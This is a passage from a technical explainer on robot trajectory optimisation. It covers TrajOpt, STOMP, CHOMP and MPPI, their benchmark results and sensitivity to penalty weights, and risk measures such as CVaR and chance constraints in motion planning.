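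The program never has to construct the hull. The algorithms that compute the distance need only the point of a shape that lies furthest in a given direction. For the hull, the program finds this point for the link at each of its two positions and takes the further one. The detailed part of the collision check takes about twice as long as before, but the trajectory needs fewer waypoints. Schulman and colleagues used only 11 for a robot arm.

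To check for collisions between two consecutive waypoints, TrajOpt uses the convex hull of a robot link's shape at both. If this hull hits an obstacle, TrajOpt divides the correction between the two waypoints according to where the contact lies. For a contact a quarter of the way along, the earlier waypoint gets three quarters of the correction and the later one gets the rest. This rule gives the correct gradient of the collision penalty in ordinary two-dimensional cases, but Schulman and colleagues do not guarantee its accuracy in three dimensions.

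The hull also removes the incentive to move through obstacles quickly, which CHOMP has to remove by multiplying its obstacle cost by speed. In TrajOpt, a faster link travels farther between two waypoints, but the hull covers that whole distance, so the link cannot skip over an obstacle.

Schulman and colleagues describe three simplifications in this check:

- **Rotation between waypoints.** A turning link moves along an arc, which can bulge out of the hull by up to rφ²/8, where φ is the angle in radians and r is the distance from the axis to the furthest point of the link. For r = 80 cm and a turn of 9 degrees, the bulge is at most 2.5 mm. Schulman and colleagues left out this correction because it was well under 1 cm in all their problems. With fewer waypoints it would matter, since a turn of 45 degrees gives a bulge of up to 6 cm.
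- **Self-collision.** The program checks for collisions between two parts of the robot only at the waypoints.
- **Link shape.** The program replaces each link by its own convex hull, so it treats the hollow of a curved bracket as solid.

The first two can make the planner miss a real collision. The third makes the planner more conservative and may rule out a safe path.

### The benchmark of 2013 and 2014

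Schulman and colleagues tested TrajOpt on 198 planning problems for one arm of the PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. The problems came from five scenes, including bookshelves, a kitchen counter and a living room. They ran TrajOpt and CHOMP starting from a straight-line path, then from several paths that each passed through one of four hand-picked intermediate postures. For comparison, they also ran two sampling planners: RRT-Connect, which grows trees from both the start and the goal, and a variant of KPIECE.

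| Planner | Share solved | Average time (s) | Relative path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajOpt, one start | 0.843 | 0.21 | 1.15 |
| TrajOpt, several starts | 0.990 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| CHOMP, one start | 0.677 | 3.16 | 1.32 |
| CHOMP, several starts | 0.833 | 6.24 | 1.33 |
| RRT-Connect | 0.838 | 0.57 | 1.55 |
| KPIECE variant | 0.833 | 1.33 | 1.63 |

The times are averages over successful runs on the computers of that time. A path length of 1 means the planner found the shortest path of all the planners on every problem.

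From a single start, TrajOpt solved 167 problems and RRT-Connect solved 166, so TrajOpt's lead in reliability came entirely from the extra starts. Its paths were shorter with one start or several. The sampling planners failed when a later verification step detected collisions in their paths that their fast, less accurate collision check had missed. CHOMP's failures included joint-limit violations in about 4% of the problems, while TrajOpt had none, as expected if every quadratic program enforces the joint limits directly.

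TrajOpt's advantage was larger on 96 problems that involved both arms, the torso and the base of the PR2, which together have 18 joint angles and positions. It solved 73% of them from one initial trajectory and 88% from several. The two sampling planners solved 41% and 51%, with 30 seconds for each problem. The CHOMP software available at the time could not handle these problems.

These figures come from particular programs more than a decade old, mostly run with default settings. They don't isolate the effect of exact penalties, because TrajOpt and CHOMP also differ in how they measure distance and how they take each step.

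### Which numbers people still choose

In a two-page summary of the method, Schulman and colleagues wrote that once the path is free of collisions, TrajOpt treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint and optimises "without compromising the other objective criteria". The x² example supports part of this claim. Any coefficient above the threshold gives the same minimum, so designers no longer have to decide how much smoothness to give up for a centimetre less penetration. But they still have to choose several other numbers, some of which have more influence than they did in CHOMP.

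The safety margin matters most. A hand 8 cm wide passing through a 16 cm gap has at most 4 cm of clearance on each side. With a 5 cm margin, no path through the gap satisfies the constraint, so TrajOpt has to find a way around or fail. CHOMP could go through and accept a small obstacle cost. Beyond the margin, TrajOpt's hinge penalty is zero, so a path that runs exactly 5 cm from a vase has a lower cost than one that stays 10 cm away if it is even slightly shorter.

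A designer who wants more clearance where there is room must add a cost term for it, and this term needs a weight. Schulman and colleagues' needle planner has such a term, alongside a required margin of 0.25 cm. In its better-performing version, raising the clearance weight from 1 to 10 increased the average clearance from 0.5 to 1.2 cm, the average path length from 11.6 to 13.1 cm, and the share of solved problems from 80% to 89%. When the needle ran close to an obstacle, the optimiser had trouble satisfying both the steering and collision constraints. A hand-set weight in the objective therefore affected whether the planner could satisfy the constraints.

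The designer also chooses tolerances. An optimiser works with rounded numbers, so it needs a threshold below which it ignores constraint violations. Some tolerances also describe the task. *FACTO* (Feng, Liang and Zheng, 2026) plans motions for an arm carrying a cup and allows the cup's axis to tilt from the vertical by a small angle that the designer sets.

The units of the constraints can matter too, because TrajOpt multiplies all violations by the same μ, whether they are distances or angles. In metres and radians, a centimetre of penetration counts as much as 0.01 radians of tilt, or about 0.6 degrees. The units make no difference if the final path satisfies every constraint, but if the optimiser gets stuck on a path that doesn't, they help determine whether that path spills the drink or hits the shelf.

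### Where TrajOpt alone proved inadequate

TrajOpt did less well in a later and much larger test. In *Improving Trajectory Optimization using a Roadmap Framework*, Dai, Orton and colleagues (2018) planned for a seven-jointed arm of the Baxter robot in four scenes, with 5,000 problems in each. They kept only problems that at least one of their planners could solve. Starting from a straight line with 30 waypoints, TrajOpt returned a path with a collision in 17.38% of cases in the easiest scene, a table with a slender pole, and in 32.06% in the hardest, a shelf full of boxes. In both scenes it failed more often than any of the four sampling planners. It was much faster, though, averaging 0.56 seconds on the table, compared with 7.32 seconds for the quickest sampling planner.

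Dai and colleagues then tried to give TrajOpt better starting paths. For each scene, they built a roadmap of 1,000 configurations and computed the shortest paths through it in advance. When TrajOpt started from one of these paths, only 0.06% of its results on the table and 1.98% on the shelf contained a collision. These percentages exclude problems for which the roadmap had no path, which made up 12.06% of those on the shelf. If those count as failures, the combined system failed on roughly 14% of the shelf problems, less than half the rate for TrajOpt alone, and on about 0.2% of the table problems.

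These runs all started from a collision-free path, so TrajOpt created the remaining collisions while shortening and smoothing it, typically between waypoints. Dai and colleagues reduced these collisions by adding waypoints until neighbouring ones were at most 0.16 radians apart.

Dai and colleagues also found that collisions could occur between waypoints even with the swept-volume penalty. The simplified treatment of rotation may explain some of these collisions, and others may come from runs that ended before the penalty reached zero. TrajOpt always returns a path, even when the optimisation has failed, and its reported collision cost did not reliably identify the failures. A high value could mean a collision or only a waypoint inside the safety margin. They therefore wrote a separate check that tests 100 extra configurations between each pair of waypoints.

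### Later packages

TrajOpt moved from the university into industrial software. In *Optimization Motion Planning with TrajOpt and Tesseract for Industrial Applications*, Armstrong and Meyer (2018) presented the Southwest Research Institute's work on TrajOpt and the planning framework Tesseract, and also covered "hybrid" planning. Researchers still use TrajOpt as a reference point. *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which plans how a robot arm puts a seat into a car, reports computation times of 1,089 milliseconds for TrajOpt and 826 milliseconds for the variant TrajOpt-IFOPT on a test case from their open-source code. It also checks its own paths on a time grid ten times finer than the one used for planning.

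Feng and colleagues argue that checking the hull between waypoints works well only with a smooth path and a good first guess. Their newer planner describes the whole trajectory as a sum of a few smooth curves, and restricts each step to directions that satisfy a linear approximation of the equality constraints. They compare it with TrajOpt on 800 arm problems, but give all the optimisers the same ball-based model of the robot and the same precomputed distances. The comparison therefore tests TrajOpt's optimisation method without its original collision geometry.

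*DRAFTO* (2026) returns to using the hinge as an ordinary weighted cost. It applies the hinge to balls that cover the robot and balances the result against smoothness with a parameter ϱ. The optimiser uses a squared version of the obstacle term, which loses the exactness of the original hinge, but the method also includes a step that repairs infeasible trajectories.

OpenSCvx, the package by Hayner and colleagues, keeps the sequence of convex approximations but handles the gaps between waypoints differently. It adds a variable that accumulates constraint violations, squared by default, continuously along the path. Within each segment, this variable may grow by at most a small tolerance ε. The tolerance cannot be zero, because the constraints would then lack a regularity property that the optimisation needs. If a user sets ε to 0.0001, with distances in metres and time in seconds, a path that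 cuts 3 cm into an obstacle for 0.1 seconds adds 0.03² × 0.1 = 0.00009 and still passes. Users therefore have to choose a tolerance that gives the clearance they want, or add a margin.

Hayner and colleagues simulated the solutions from five packages to a standard test problem with a forbidden region, and only OpenSCvx's solution stayed out of the region. Its reported cost was 3.89, compared with 3.36 for the other four, partly because it used a fixed number of waypoints while the others added more during solving.

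Hayner and colleagues say that choosing penalty weights takes expertise and time. OpenSCvx can adjust the weights automatically. TrajOpt multiplies one shared coefficient by ten, whereas OpenSCvx can raise the weight of each constraint separately, by an amount that depends on how badly the current path violates it. The user still sets the convergence tolerances, and tuning can still change the result. For a spacecraft that glides back to Earth and should land as far north as possible, a fast setting took 1.87 seconds and a slower one took 2.31 seconds, but the slower setting produced a trajectory that ended 0.04 degrees of latitude, or about 4 km, further north.

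## How STOMP minimises costs that have no gradient

CHOMP and TrajOpt both require the gradient of the cost, which is how the cost changes when a joint turns slightly. Some costs, such as a yes-or-no collision check, have no useful gradient. STOMP can handle such costs because it only compares their values for random variations of the path.

### One iteration

Kalakrishnan and colleagues describe a loop of five steps:

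1. Draw several smooth random variations of the current path.
2. Compute the cost of each variation at every time step.
3. At each time step, turn the costs into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight for the lowest cost.
4. At each time step, take the weighted average of the random shifts.
5. Smooth the list of averaged shifts and add it to the path.

The program repeats the loop until the total cost settles.

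STOMP measures the roughness of a path θ by the sum of squared accelerations, written θᵀRθ. It draws the waypoint shifts for each variation from a normal distribution with covariance R⁻¹, because moving every waypoint independently would shake the arm. Each variation then bends the whole path gently and leaves the start and goal in place. CHOMP uses such an inverse to spread corrections, and STOMP also uses it to generate the variations. If a variation takes a joint past its limit, STOMP clips it there.

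Scoring each time step separately lets STOMP combine parts of different variations. If one variation clears the shelf in the first second but hits a vase in the third, and another hits the shelf but clears the vase, the first gets a large weight early and the second gets one later. STOMP's predecessor, PI², instead weights variations at each time step by the sum of all costs from then until the end (*Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation*, Stulp and Sigaud, 2012, compares PI² with similar methods). Kalakrishnan and colleagues found that STOMP converged much faster without this sum. They assumed that the cost at a waypoint depends on that waypoint alone, which is only approximately true of their cost, because speed and torque also depend on the neighbouring waypoints.

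The weights can change abruptly between time steps, so the averaged shifts may be jagged. STOMP smooths them with R⁻¹, after scaling each column so that its largest entry is 1/N, where N is the number of waypoints. If the averaged shift is 5 degrees at one of 100 time steps and zero at the rest, that waypoint moves by at most 0.05 degrees. If many neighbouring time steps have the same shift, their contributions add up. The designer has to choose the size of the noise but not a step size.

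### How random variations replace a slope

STOMP starts from a slightly different goal than CHOMP. It looks for the path whose random variations have the lowest average cost.

Suppose a cost function is 10 when the hand touches a wall and 0 otherwise. When the hand is 2 cm from the wall, both the cost and its slope are zero. If the variations scatter around the hand's position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about 16% of them touch the wall, and the average cost is 1.6. At 4 cm, about 2% touch it and the average is 0.23. The average cost therefore falls as the hand moves away from the wall, even where the cost itself is flat. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a program can estimate the slope of this average from cost values alone.

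The noise thus acts as a soft safety margin, even though the cost function doesn't include one. If a designer reduces the noise to make the search more precise, the path can also run closer to the wall.

Noise can also move a path out of a local minimum that is narrow compared with the spread of the noise. Some related random methods are guaranteed to find the global minimum, but Jordana and colleagues point out that such guarantees hold only in the limit and have little practical impact. Kalakrishnan and colleagues, who developed STOMP, call it a local optimiser.

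STOMP adapted the exponential weights in step 3 from earlier learning methods rather than deriving them from the average cost. Yu, Chang and Chen (2026) later supplied an interpretation in *PISTO*, proving that minimising the average cost is equivalent to fitting a bell-shaped distribution of paths, with a fixed spread, to a distribution in which a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

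### The cost terms

Kalakrishnan and colleagues add up three terms at each time step, and handle smoothness separately through R:

- **Obstacles.** Overlapping spheres stand in for the robot's body. Each sphere costs max(ε + r − d, 0) times its speed, where ε is the safety margin, r is the radius and d is the signed distance at the centre. This combines the hinge from TrajOpt with CHOMP's correction for speed.
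- **Task constraints.** The cost is the size of each violation, such as how far the gripper tilts.
- **Motor torque.** A model of the arm's mass gives the torque that each joint needs for the movement, and the cost adds up the absolute values.

The three terms have different units, but the published formula shows no weights, so a designer still has to decide how much a newton metre counts relative to a centimetre.

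The obstacle term uses distances even though STOMP doesn't need a gradient. Kalakrishnan and colleagues say that a yes-or-no cost would also work, but more slowly. With a yes-or-no cost, if four of ten variations are free of collisions at a time step, those four share the weight and the path moves towards their average. If all ten collide, their costs are equal and don't indicate which direction is better. With signed distances, STOMP can still give more weight to the variation closest to the obstacle's surface.

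In *PRISMPLAN*, Wu, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that a yes-or-no cost would remove the cost differences that STOMP needs. That seems too strong, since Yu and colleagues charged a fixed penalty for any detected collision in their tests, and STOMP still solved about two thirds of the problems. *Guided Stochastic Optimization for Motion Planning* (2019) combines yes-or-no collision flags with an extra cost for coming within 20 cm of a collision.

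A designer can in principle give STOMP any cost that a program can compute, but the software may not allow it. The current ROS guide to running STOMP in MoveIt lists support for custom cost functions through the planner's standard interface as still under investigation.

### How one large penalty hides the other costs

At each time step, STOMP gives a variation with cost S a weight proportional to

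exp(−h × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min))

where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest costs among the variations at that time step. The number h is the sensitivity, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues set it to 10.

If three variations have costs of 1, 2 and 5, the fractions in the formula are 0, 0.25 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 0.082 and 0.00005, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.92, 0.08 and nearly 0.

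A designer might set the penalty for hitting a vase at a million to make sure it never happens. If the third variation hits the vase, the fraction for the second variation falls from 0.25 to 0.000001. The first two variations then get weights of almost exactly 0.5 each, even though one has twice the cost of the other.

This can keep the path inside the vase. Suppose the current path runs through the vase. The first variation turns the shoulder 6 degrees to the left, the second turns it 6 degrees to the right, and the third leaves it where it is. With costs of 1, 2 and 5, the average shift before smoothing is 5.1 degrees to the left. If the third cost is a million instead of 5, the first two variations get almost equal weight, so their turns cancel and the average shift is zero. New random draws will rarely balance so exactly, but which side the path takes now depends on chance, because the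 difference between the first two costs has no noticeable effect.

The large penalty makes smaller cost differences negligible only when some variations incur it and others don't. If all three variations hit the vase, the penalty of a million cancels out of the formula and the smaller differences matter again. Multiplying every cost by 100 has no effect, because that factor cancels out too.

Weights based on rank also avoid the problem. The cross-entropy method, which Stulp and Sigaud include in their comparison, sorts the samples by cost and gives the best few equal weights. A cost of a million then has the same effect as a cost of 5 at the same rank, but the best samples get equal weights even when their costs differ widely.

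The ROS guide's example file sets h to 0.5, which would turn costs of 1, 2 and 5 into weights of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.24. According to the guide, a higher h makes STOMP converge faster but less robustly, with less repeatable results.

### The shelf experiments of 2011

Kalakrishnan and colleagues tested STOMP on a simulated PR2 in front of a shelf with 15 compartments, seven of which the robot's right arm could reach. Planning from each reachable compartment to each of the other six gave 42 problems. They ran each one five times, starting from a straight line in configuration space. Each iteration used five new variations of the trajectory and the five best from earlier iterations, and each run was limited to 500 iterations.

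| | STOMP | CHOMP | STOMP with upright gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 210 of 210 | 149 of 210 | 196 of 210 |
| Average time to success (s) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.86 |
| Average iterations to success | 52 | 167 | 110 |

STOMP needed fewer iterations than CHOMP, but each iteration took longer because STOMP had to score several paths. The running times come from 2011 computers.

In the first two columns, both optimisers minimised the same obstacle and smoothness costs, so CHOMP's 61 failures do not show that the cost function was wrong. A designer who saw only those failures might have raised the obstacle weight or widened the safety margin, even though a different search could find a collision-free path without changing the cost function.

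Keeping the gripper upright roughly doubled the number of iterations. STOMP draws the noise for each joint separately, so a variation that turns the elbow usually tilts the gripper unless the wrist happens to turn the other way. This may explain part of the increase.

The comparison is limited because all 42 problems involve the same shelf, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues did not test CHOMP's randomised variant, which they had found difficult to tune and which needed several restarts. However, *Guided Stochastic Optimization for Motion Planning* later reported 600 planning queries for a six-jointed arm that picks objects from three different shelves, and CHOMP succeeded more often than any variant of STOMP. But when the task was to open a drawer, CHOMP's success rate was well below that of the other planners. With STOMP's noise at its default standard deviation of 1.0, the variations often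 strayed far from the starting path and many runs failed, so the team reduced it to 0.1 for every joint.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues also tested the torque term, with ten runs of a movement around a pole. The arm stretched out without the term, but when it was included the planner usually found one of two solutions, pulling the whole arm down or folding the elbow in. Because the movement was slow, most of the torque went into holding the arm up, and both postures reduced that torque midway through.

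The choice between the two solutions could affect someone standing nearby or a glass on the table below the arm. The cost has no term for either, so the posture the robot adopts can depend on STOMP's random sampling.

### The same weighting while the robot moves

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses exponential weights to replan during a movement. Evangelos Theodorou worked on both STOMP and the first version of MPPI. Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) tested that version on a simulated cart with a pole, a race car and a four-rotor aircraft in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*.

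MPPI varies the commands to the motors instead of the waypoints. A simulator predicts the movement each sequence of commands would produce, and the program scores that movement and takes a weighted average of the random changes. The robot carries out only the first command. The program then shifts the remaining commands forward by one step and uses them as the starting point for the next round. Williams and colleagues replanned 50 times a second and ran the simulations in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

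Like PI², MPPI weights each command by the costs from that moment on, because a command affects everything that happens after it. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) contrasts CHOMP and STOMP, which mainly optimise the geometry of a path and treat motor limits as secondary, with MPPI, which plans and controls in one loop. Robot arms can now run this loop too. *Real-Time Dynamics-Based Torque-Sampling MPPI for Compliant and Force Aware Manipulation* (2026) describes a program that does this by varying the joint torques.

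The aircraft had to fly through a forest of cylinders as fast as possible. Williams and colleagues gave MPPI a cost with a penalty of 1,000 for a crash. The rival controller approximated its cost by a quadratic function and could not use this sudden jump, so they gave it a steep penalty for being near obstacles instead. MPPI flew faster and closer to the obstacles. Unlike the shelf experiment, this comparison changed both the search and the cost. MPPI's cost also had a term for nearness, 350 × exp(−d/12), where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If d is in metres, moving from contact to a clearance of one metre lowers this term only from 350 to 322. The cost therefore did little to keep the aircraft away from obstacles as long as it did not crash.

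Williams and colleagues did not divide by the range of the costs. Their weights are proportional to exp(−S/λ), where λ is a fixed number called the temperature. With λ = 0.4, costs of 1, 2 and 5 get the same weights as in STOMP, but the two rules respond differently when the costs change:

| Costs | Weights with STOMP's rule, h = 10 | Weights with a fixed temperature of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 |
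| 1, 2 and 1,000,000 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 |
| 100, 200 and 500 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

A fixed temperature solves the problem of the large penalty, but it makes the result depend on the scale of the cost. If a designer multiplies every term by 100, the best variation gets all the weight and STOMP no longer averages the variations.

Current MPPI programs deal with this in several ways. *Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (2026) divides by the range of the costs, as STOMP does, because raw exponentials can round to zero or put too much weight on a few candidates. This brings back the sensitivity to one very large cost among the candidates. In *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the cost terms and their weights, so nobody knows the scale in advance, and the program resets the temperature in every planning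 round to reach a target effective number of samples. Two equal weights give an effective number of 2, while weights of 0.92 and 0.08 give about 1.2.

A designer can also leave out the large penalty and give invalid simulations a weight of zero, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) allows. The textbook subtracts only the lowest cost, which prevents rounding problems without changing the weights. If every simulation is invalid, there is nothing to average, so the controller needs a backup plan.

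### STOMP and CHOMP on one cost in 2026

Comparisons of planners often measure differences in the surrounding software along with differences in the search, because each program has its own collision checker and robot model. Wu and colleagues removed this difference with PrismPlan, a system that runs six planners on a GPU with the same collision geometry and the same final collision test.

STOMP and CHOMP also use the same obstacle cost, a sum of hinges over the spheres that represent the robot. STOMP compares this cost across its random variations of the trajectory. CHOMP estimates the gradient by moving each joint slightly in both directions and taking the difference in cost. Each planner had two seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved, excluding those whose goal involved a collision. The last column shows results for a parallel version of the sampling planner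 RRT-Connect.

| Robot | Joints | STOMP | CHOMP | RRT-Connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 7 | 78.6% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Fetch | 8 | 8.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Baxter, both arms | 14 | 16.9% | 0% | 90.1% |

On the full set of 800 Panda problems, STOMP solved 617 and CHOMP solved 80. CHOMP solved the same 80 whether it had one second or two, and whether it was limited to 100 iterations or 100,000. CHOMP started from a straight line without restarts, so more time could not help once it had reached a local minimum, whereas STOMP kept drawing new variations.

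Before running these tests, Wu and colleagues found that iteration limits of 20 for STOMP and 100 for CHOMP ended runs after about 1% of the allotted time. They removed the limits, which would have made both planners look fast and weak for a reason unrelated to their methods.

STOMP solved all 100 Panda problems with an open box, but only 26 of 100 in a cage and 21 of 100 that required reaching under a table. Wu and colleagues conclude that differences between kinds of planner depend more on the number of joints than on clutter. STOMP's results fit this only partly, because it did worse with the eight-joint Fetch than with the fourteen-joint Baxter, although the two robots were tested in different scenes.

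Using the same cost with different search methods isolates the effect of the search, but that cost may suit one method better than another. Wu and colleagues' hinge costs lack the smooth curve and the speed factor of CHOMP's original obstacle cost. Yu and colleagues took Panda problems from the same public collection and ran MoveIt's existing CHOMP and STOMP programs, also starting from straight lines. CHOMP solved 63% and STOMP 68%, a gap of 5 percentage points, compared with 67 in PrismPlan. The selection of problems and the settings also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of CHOMP's poor result in PrismPlan comes from the cost.

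Yu and colleagues' planner, PISTO, solved 89% in about half the time. It keeps STOMP's random variations and exponential weights but limits how far the distribution of sampled paths can shift in one iteration. Here too, changing the search raised the success rate.

Wu and colleagues recommend using STOMP and CHOMP in cluttered scenes to refine a collision-free path rather than to find one. Dai and colleagues' results with TrajOpt and a roadmap support this advice. When STOMP is used this way in MoveIt, the number of iterations allowed after the planner has a valid path is worth checking. The example file in the ROS guide sets it to zero, which leaves little or no time for refinement.

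## How risk enters the cost

CHOMP, TrajOpt and STOMP score a trajectory as if every obstacle's position were known exactly. But a camera-based estimate of a vase's position may be off by a few centimetres, and a person may step into the arm's way. Designers usually guard against these risks with a safety margin, which is easy to compute but does not measure the probability of a collision.

Suppose an arm passes the vase with 5 cm of clearance, and the camera's error follows a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the probability that the vase stands in the arm's path is about 0.6%. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, it is about 11%, but the cost function gives both cases the same score. To keep the probability at 1%, the designer would need a margin of 4.7 cm in the first case and 9.3 cm in the second.

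Explicit treatments of risk model a range of possible outcomes, so each trajectory has a probability distribution over costs. A risk measure turns that distribution into a single number, which the optimiser can minimise.

### Two paths under seven rules

Path A is short and normally costs 1, but it has a 1% chance of a collision that costs 100. Path B is a detour and always costs 3.

The expected cost is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Path A has a 0.99 probability of costing 1 and a 0.01 probability of costing 100, so its expected cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. To penalise risk, designers often add a multiple of the cost's variance to the expected cost. Another option is the exponential cost, (1/σ) ln E[exp(σZ)], where Z is the random cost, E is the average and σ sets how much weight high costs get.

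Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. For path A, these are the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost 1, so its CVaR is (1 × 100 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 20.8.

| Rule | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.99 | 3 | A |
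| Mean plus 0.1 × variance | 11.69 | 3 | B |
| Exponential cost, σ = 0.01 | 2.68 | 3 | A |
| Exponential cost, σ = 0.1 | 54.0 | 3 | B |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | 3 | A |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 20.8 | 3 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 3 | B |

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event without changing the rest of the cost. A 5% limit on the chance of collision permits path A, while a 0.5% limit rules it out. Like VaR, the constraint doesn't account for how bad the event is. If the collision cost a million instead of 100, path A would have the same VaR and meet the same chance constraints, but its CVaR would rise to about 200,000.

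For simple kinds of uncertainty, a chance constraint amounts to a calculated safety margin, like the 4.7 and 9.3 cm above. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), which covers planning for groups of robots, implements the constraint as an expanded safety distance. Its CVaR version instead uses the worst share of a set of random samples.

Papers also define the CVaR level in two ways. In *DR2-MPPI*, by Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), a level of 0.95 means averaging the worst 5% of outcomes. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, instead uses the level for the share of outcomes averaged, so a designer who copied 0.95 from DR2-MPPI into RCSP would average the worst 95%. Path A would then score 2.04 and beat path B.

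### Which measure should a robot use?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, took their answer from finance. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. The size of the deposit is the risk, and they argue that any sensible rule for setting it should satisfy six axioms:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large (monotonicity).
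- A certain extra cost of 10 raises the deposit by 10 (translation invariance).
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit (positive homogeneity).
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).
- If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposits add up without a discount (comonotone additivity).
- Two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit (law invariance).

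Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six properties, but mean plus variance violates even the first. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely disturbances, in which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but its costs are more spread out. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.4375, so the robot picks the second. Majumdar and Pavone say this measure satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged.

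Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive, which means the VaR of two combined costs can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, explains subadditivity with the financial rule that "a merger does not create extra risk". Suppose two robots independently take path A, which has a cost of 1 without a collision and 100 with one. Each robot has a 1% chance of colliding, so its VaR at a level of 1.5% is 1. The chance that at least one of them collides is 1.99%, which is above that level, so the VaR of the pair is 101, while their separate VaRs add up to only 2.

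The exponential cost depends on the units in which costs are measured. If a designer multiplies every cost by ten and leaves σ at 0.01, path A scores 540 and path B scores 30, so the preference in the table flips even though the paths are the same.

The finance literature calls a risk measure coherent if it satisfies the first four axioms. Every such measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the forecast does. Raising the chance of a collision on path A from 1% to 20% gives an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8 again. CVaR therefore also protects against some errors in the forecast.

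The argument has had some influence. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. In robotics, *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), a paper on planning routes over rough ground, uses CVaR because it is coherent.

Majumdar and Pavone show that the measures satisfying all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. These measures range from the expected cost to the worst case, so a designer still has to choose the level.

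They also question their own axioms. The fourth and fifth concern spreading risk over separate activities, but a humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on a target as independent jobs. They leave open whether to abandon both axioms for such low-level control. They also accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions.

The deposit also makes sense only if costs are amounts of money, which Majumdar and Pavone assume at the outset. The smoothness cost in CHOMP or TrajOpt is a sum of squared angles, and nobody could say what deposit would cover it, so the case for the axioms is weaker for such costs.

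Decisions based on CVaR can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose an arm will find a cupboard door open or closed with equal probability. If the door is open, the rest of the job costs 0, 0 or 20 with equal probability, and if it is closed, the job always costs 10. The designer has the robot accept a plan only if its CVaR, here the average cost of the worst two thirds of outcomes, is at most 10. Once the arm reaches the door, the CVaR is 10 whether the door is open or closed, so the robot would accept the plan. At the start, however, the worst four of the six equally likely outcomes cost 20, 10, 10 and 10, which averages 12.5, so the robot would reject the same plan.

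Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, backwards from the end of the plan, which gives 10 in this example. They concede that the nested result is harder to interpret. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of measures for the worst outcomes, likewise states that static coherent measures are inadequate when conditions change over time.

### Rare events and small samples

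A planner is rarely given the exact probability of a collision, such as the 1% for path A. It usually has a set of random forecasts, for example of where a pedestrian might walk. The probability that none of 100 independent forecasts includes an event with a 1% chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 20 forecasts it is 82%. When no forecast includes the collision, path A has a cost of 1 in all of them, and even the worst-case rule selects it.

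With 20 forecasts, the worst 5% is a single forecast. In 82% of planning rounds, the estimated CVaR of path A is then 1, and in the rest it is 100, although the true value is 20.8. If the robot draws new forecasts in every round, it may keep switching between the two paths.

Sharma (2026), in *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy*, found this kind of instability in a driving simulator. With two samples, the CVaR estimate changed sharply from one planning step to the next, and the car often got stuck behind an obstacle and eventually hit it. Sharma's alternative compares the whole distribution of safety violations with an ideal one with none, and runs a separate optimisation to pick the few samples that best represent a larger set. This method gave steadier estimates in the same simulations, but the samples it picks can't include a rare event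 that is missing from the larger set.

In *RAP* (Risk-Aware Prediction), Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) move the handling of risk from the planner to the forecaster. The forecaster is a neural network that turns random numbers into possible future paths of a pedestrian or vehicle. They train it in the usual way and then freeze it. A second network learns to shift the random numbers towards dangerous paths, staying as close to the original distribution as possible, until the average cost of the shifted forecasts equals the CVaR of the original ones.

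For path A, such a forecaster would show the collision in 20% of its forecasts instead of 1%, and the plain average cost would be 20.8. A planner that minimises expected cost can therefore become more cautious without any change to its optimiser.

The many samples are still needed, but only during training, when Nishimura and colleagues estimated each risk from 64 and later 256 forecasts. On a dataset of real traffic, the second network took four days and ten hours to train on one GPU, compared with just over six hours for the original forecaster.

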